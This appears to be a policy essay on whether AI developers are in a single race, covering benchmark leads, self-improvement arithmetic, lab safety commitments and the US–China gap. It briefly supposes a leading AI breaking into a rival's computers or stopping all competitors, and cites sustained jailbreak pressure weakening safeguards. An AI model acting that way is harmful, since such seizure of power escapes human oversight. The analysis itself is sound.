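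Released models can be a misleading guide to how far ahead a developer is, as the ECI scores for November show. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 173.4, 3.6 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon in second place. The best score had been rising by about 15 points a year, so this lead was equal to almost three months of progress. Eight days after Fable's release, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched its score. OpenAI can't have built Astra in eight days, so it must have been much closer to Fable's developer than the two companies' public models suggested.

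Some companies do well with other companies' models. Fugu, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, sends each task to whichever of several leading models suits it best. In a comparison by Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, Fugu Ultra scored higher than Anthropic's Mythos models on graduate science questions (95.5% to 94.6%) and a command-line test (82.1% to 80.4%), but lower on real software problems (73.7% to 80.3%).

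Suppose one model scores 90% in coding and 60% in medicine, and another scores 60% in coding and 90% in medicine. A system that always picked the better model for the subject would score 90% in both and dominate them. Its maker would lead in the most demanding sense, with the best score on every test, without having trained either model. But the maker would depend on its rivals, who could raise their prices or refuse to sell. Sakana's results are good evidence of its product's value, but only weak evidence of what Sakana could build by itself.

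### From one scale to one race

People often go from the idea that AI has one scale to the idea that developers are in one race, which somebody will win. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. AI capability lies on a single scale.
2. Every developer has one position on that scale.
3. What a developer gains depends on whether it is first.
4. Whoever is first at some point will stay first.

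Together these would make AI development one race with one winner, but each goes beyond the evidence.

A single scale can separate the best models from those of two years ago, but it works much less well for comparing Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which each lead on several tests. These close rivals are the contenders for first place, so the scale is least reliable for the comparison on which the argument most depends.

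Ranking developers means choosing whether to count unreleased models, whether to compare each developer's best model or its whole range, and which test setup to use. These choices can be made to suit a particular purpose. A government worried about cyberattacks, for example, might compare the model from each company that is best at hacking, even if it hasn't been released. A ranking made for another purpose could put the developers in a different order.

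Sometimes only first place matters. For example, only one company can be the first to patent an invention. But a hospital that uses the second-best model still gets nearly all the benefit, and a company with a slightly weaker model can earn more by selling it cheaply. Safety can also depend on what a model can do rather than how it ranks. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the danger is about the same whether it ranks first or fifth.

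So far, no company has kept first place for long, as the frequent changes at the top of the ECI show. A company might still gain a permanent lead, perhaps because its AI systems improved themselves too fast for anyone to catch up. That is a claim about how AI will develop, and it doesn't follow from AI progress having a single scale.

A race can have one winner without a single scale of ability. A decathlon tests ten different abilities, and it has one winner because the organisers have agreed on how to add up the points and when to stop. If one company could use its AI to prevent all others from competing, it would be the only winner even if its system were worse than a rival's at medicine, law and art. So people who fear a race with one winner need evidence about the prize and whether the winner could keep it, more than evidence about how many dimensions AI progress has.

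### If AI research is the ability that counts

The strongest case for a single ranking relies on one ability, automating AI research. If AI systems can design better AI systems, a developer that leads in this ability could soon lead in everything else. Its present scores in law or medicine would matter little, because it could improve them later.

Suppose developer X scores 60 in both coding and medicine and gains 10 points a year. Developer Y scores 50 in both but gains 30 points a year because its research is automated. Y is behind in both today and will overtake X in both after six months. We could predict this from a ranking by research speed, but not from a ranking by current scores.

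This works only if the gains spread across abilities. If Y's research systems improve coding by 30 points a year but medicine by only 5, Y never catches up in medicine. Evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that gains come fastest on tasks where a program can check the answers, so automated research might first widen the differences between abilities.

It's also less obvious than it seems that self-improvement would leave followers further behind. Suppose the leader and the follower go through the same process of self-improvement, and the follower starts three months later. However fast the process is, the follower will reach each level three months after the leader. What changes is how much progress fits into those three months:

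| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

These figures assume a measure that can double, such as the length of task a system can complete. If Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, as METR estimated, that would be like moving from the first row to the second. At a doubling time of one month, even a three-month lead could matter a great deal, because the leader might be able to do things that the follower couldn't resist or copy in time, such as breaking into the follower's computers.

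A follower doesn't have to go through the same process. It would go more slowly and fall further behind if it had fewer chips, and it could skip some of the work if it had access to the leader's methods. Any part of research that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a long training run to finish, would limit both companies.

The reply therefore shows that a single ranking, by one ability chosen for its consequences, could become important even if AI systems remain as uneven as they are now. Today's published measures can't produce that ranking. The highest score on a general index is at best indirect evidence of which developer is improving fastest.

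### Promises that depend on rivals

Several commitments already depend on someone being able to tell which developer is ahead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project had good values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The company suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

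Keeping this promise would require a forecast about the best systems in any laboratory, including unreleased ones, and no index provides one. By the charter's definition, AGI needs many abilities, so when it arrives depends on the ability that AI is slowest to develop. A company could top every index and still be further from AGI than a rival that had made more progress on long-term memory or judgment.

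The trigger might also apply to more than one project. Someone who expects AGI soon could give Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. Whether a rival had come close "before" OpenAI would then depend on differences too small for any public measure to detect.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once gave the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post about the model of that name. The post adds that this was never a firm public commitment. One commenter suggested that Anthropic might have an internal definition of "meaningfully" that allowed the model's release.

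Such a promise would be fairly easy to check because it concerns only released models, which outsiders can test. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Artificial Analysis scored it nearly five points above any other company's best model. That launch advanced the frontier by most definitions.

Some safety frameworks also have clauses about competitors. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

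This clause depends on whether a rival has released a model past a threshold, not on who is best overall. Current tests can partly establish whether a rival has done so. Outsiders can measure a released model's hacking skills and try to get around its safeguards, as Gray Swan does. But they would have to apply OpenAI's definition of high risk to a model that its developer had assessed by different rules. They would also need to test for long enough, since Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

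When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it said it would delay development if it believed both that it had a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. To have that lead, Anthropic must be ahead of every competitor's best system, including unreleased ones, which it can only guess at.

Under a condition like this, if three companies are level, each can truthfully say that it has no significant lead, so none has to delay, even if all three consider the risk serious. In late November, Fable 5.2 was three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on one index and level with it on another, so a company could defend either answer about whether it had a significant lead by choosing the index.

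Amodei calls his wider strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition pushes others to adopt them. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. In a review of Amodei's second essay on slowing AI development, thezvi notes that by Amodei's account a company can do this from second place or a shared first. If so, Anthropic has to be good enough to attract staff and customers, but the strategy gives it little reason to seek first place on an index.

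### How far ahead is enough

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that US companies' lead over China limits how far democracies can slow AI development. If they slow down by more than that lead, he writes, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

The arithmetic is sound if Chinese companies keep up their own pace. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and Chinese companies now improve equally fast. If the Americans stopped completely, they would lose their lead in six months. If they continued at half speed, the lead would last twelve months, by which time they would have given up six months of progress. In both cases, the Americans can give up as much progress as their original lead before the Chinese companies catch up.

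But Chinese companies learn partly from American models, so their pace may depend on the leader's. If they also dropped to half speed because there was less to copy, the gap would never close. Amodei's limit therefore depends on both the present lag and how fast China could advance without American models to learn from. The lag in released models is roughly known, but estimates of that speed are little more than guesses, and the unreleased models on both sides add uncertainty.

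In the second essay, Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also believes the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and that the United States has ways to manage the risk from China.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None of them had a clear answer, though several said that stricter export controls would increase the lead and make them more comfortable with slowing down.

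Qian's explanation is that the debate treats several contests as one "AI race". Chinese models have consistently been months behind on general ability. But people cite China's talent, electricity or data as signs that it will soon catch up, or its success in selling and spreading AI as a sign that it is winning anyway. A country can lead in any of these and still have less capable models.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of the country's consumption, and power is of little use for AI without advanced chips, which China lacks. A short American slowdown wouldn't change that. Qian similarly doubts that China has a decisive advantage in data, because only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and companies in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

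The evidence on talent is more mixed. Of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-educated researchers in a sample who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. This counts against a mass return to China, but the sample leaves out people who never left China. Qian also points out that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, but that could equally suggest that a small team can stay within months of the leader.

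The answer to Qian's question depends on what the lead is for. Suppose developers want three months to improve their monitoring before they train a stronger model, and the best estimate of the lead is six months. If that estimate is at most two months too high, the lead is at least four months, which is enough. If they want a year, they would need an agreement with China or a way to slow Chinese projects too.

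Current measures are good enough for the three-month case if the hidden models don't change the results much. They can't show when democracies have met Amodei's goal of keeping their lead "as large as possible", because any lead could be larger. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could then become a permanent argument against slowing down.
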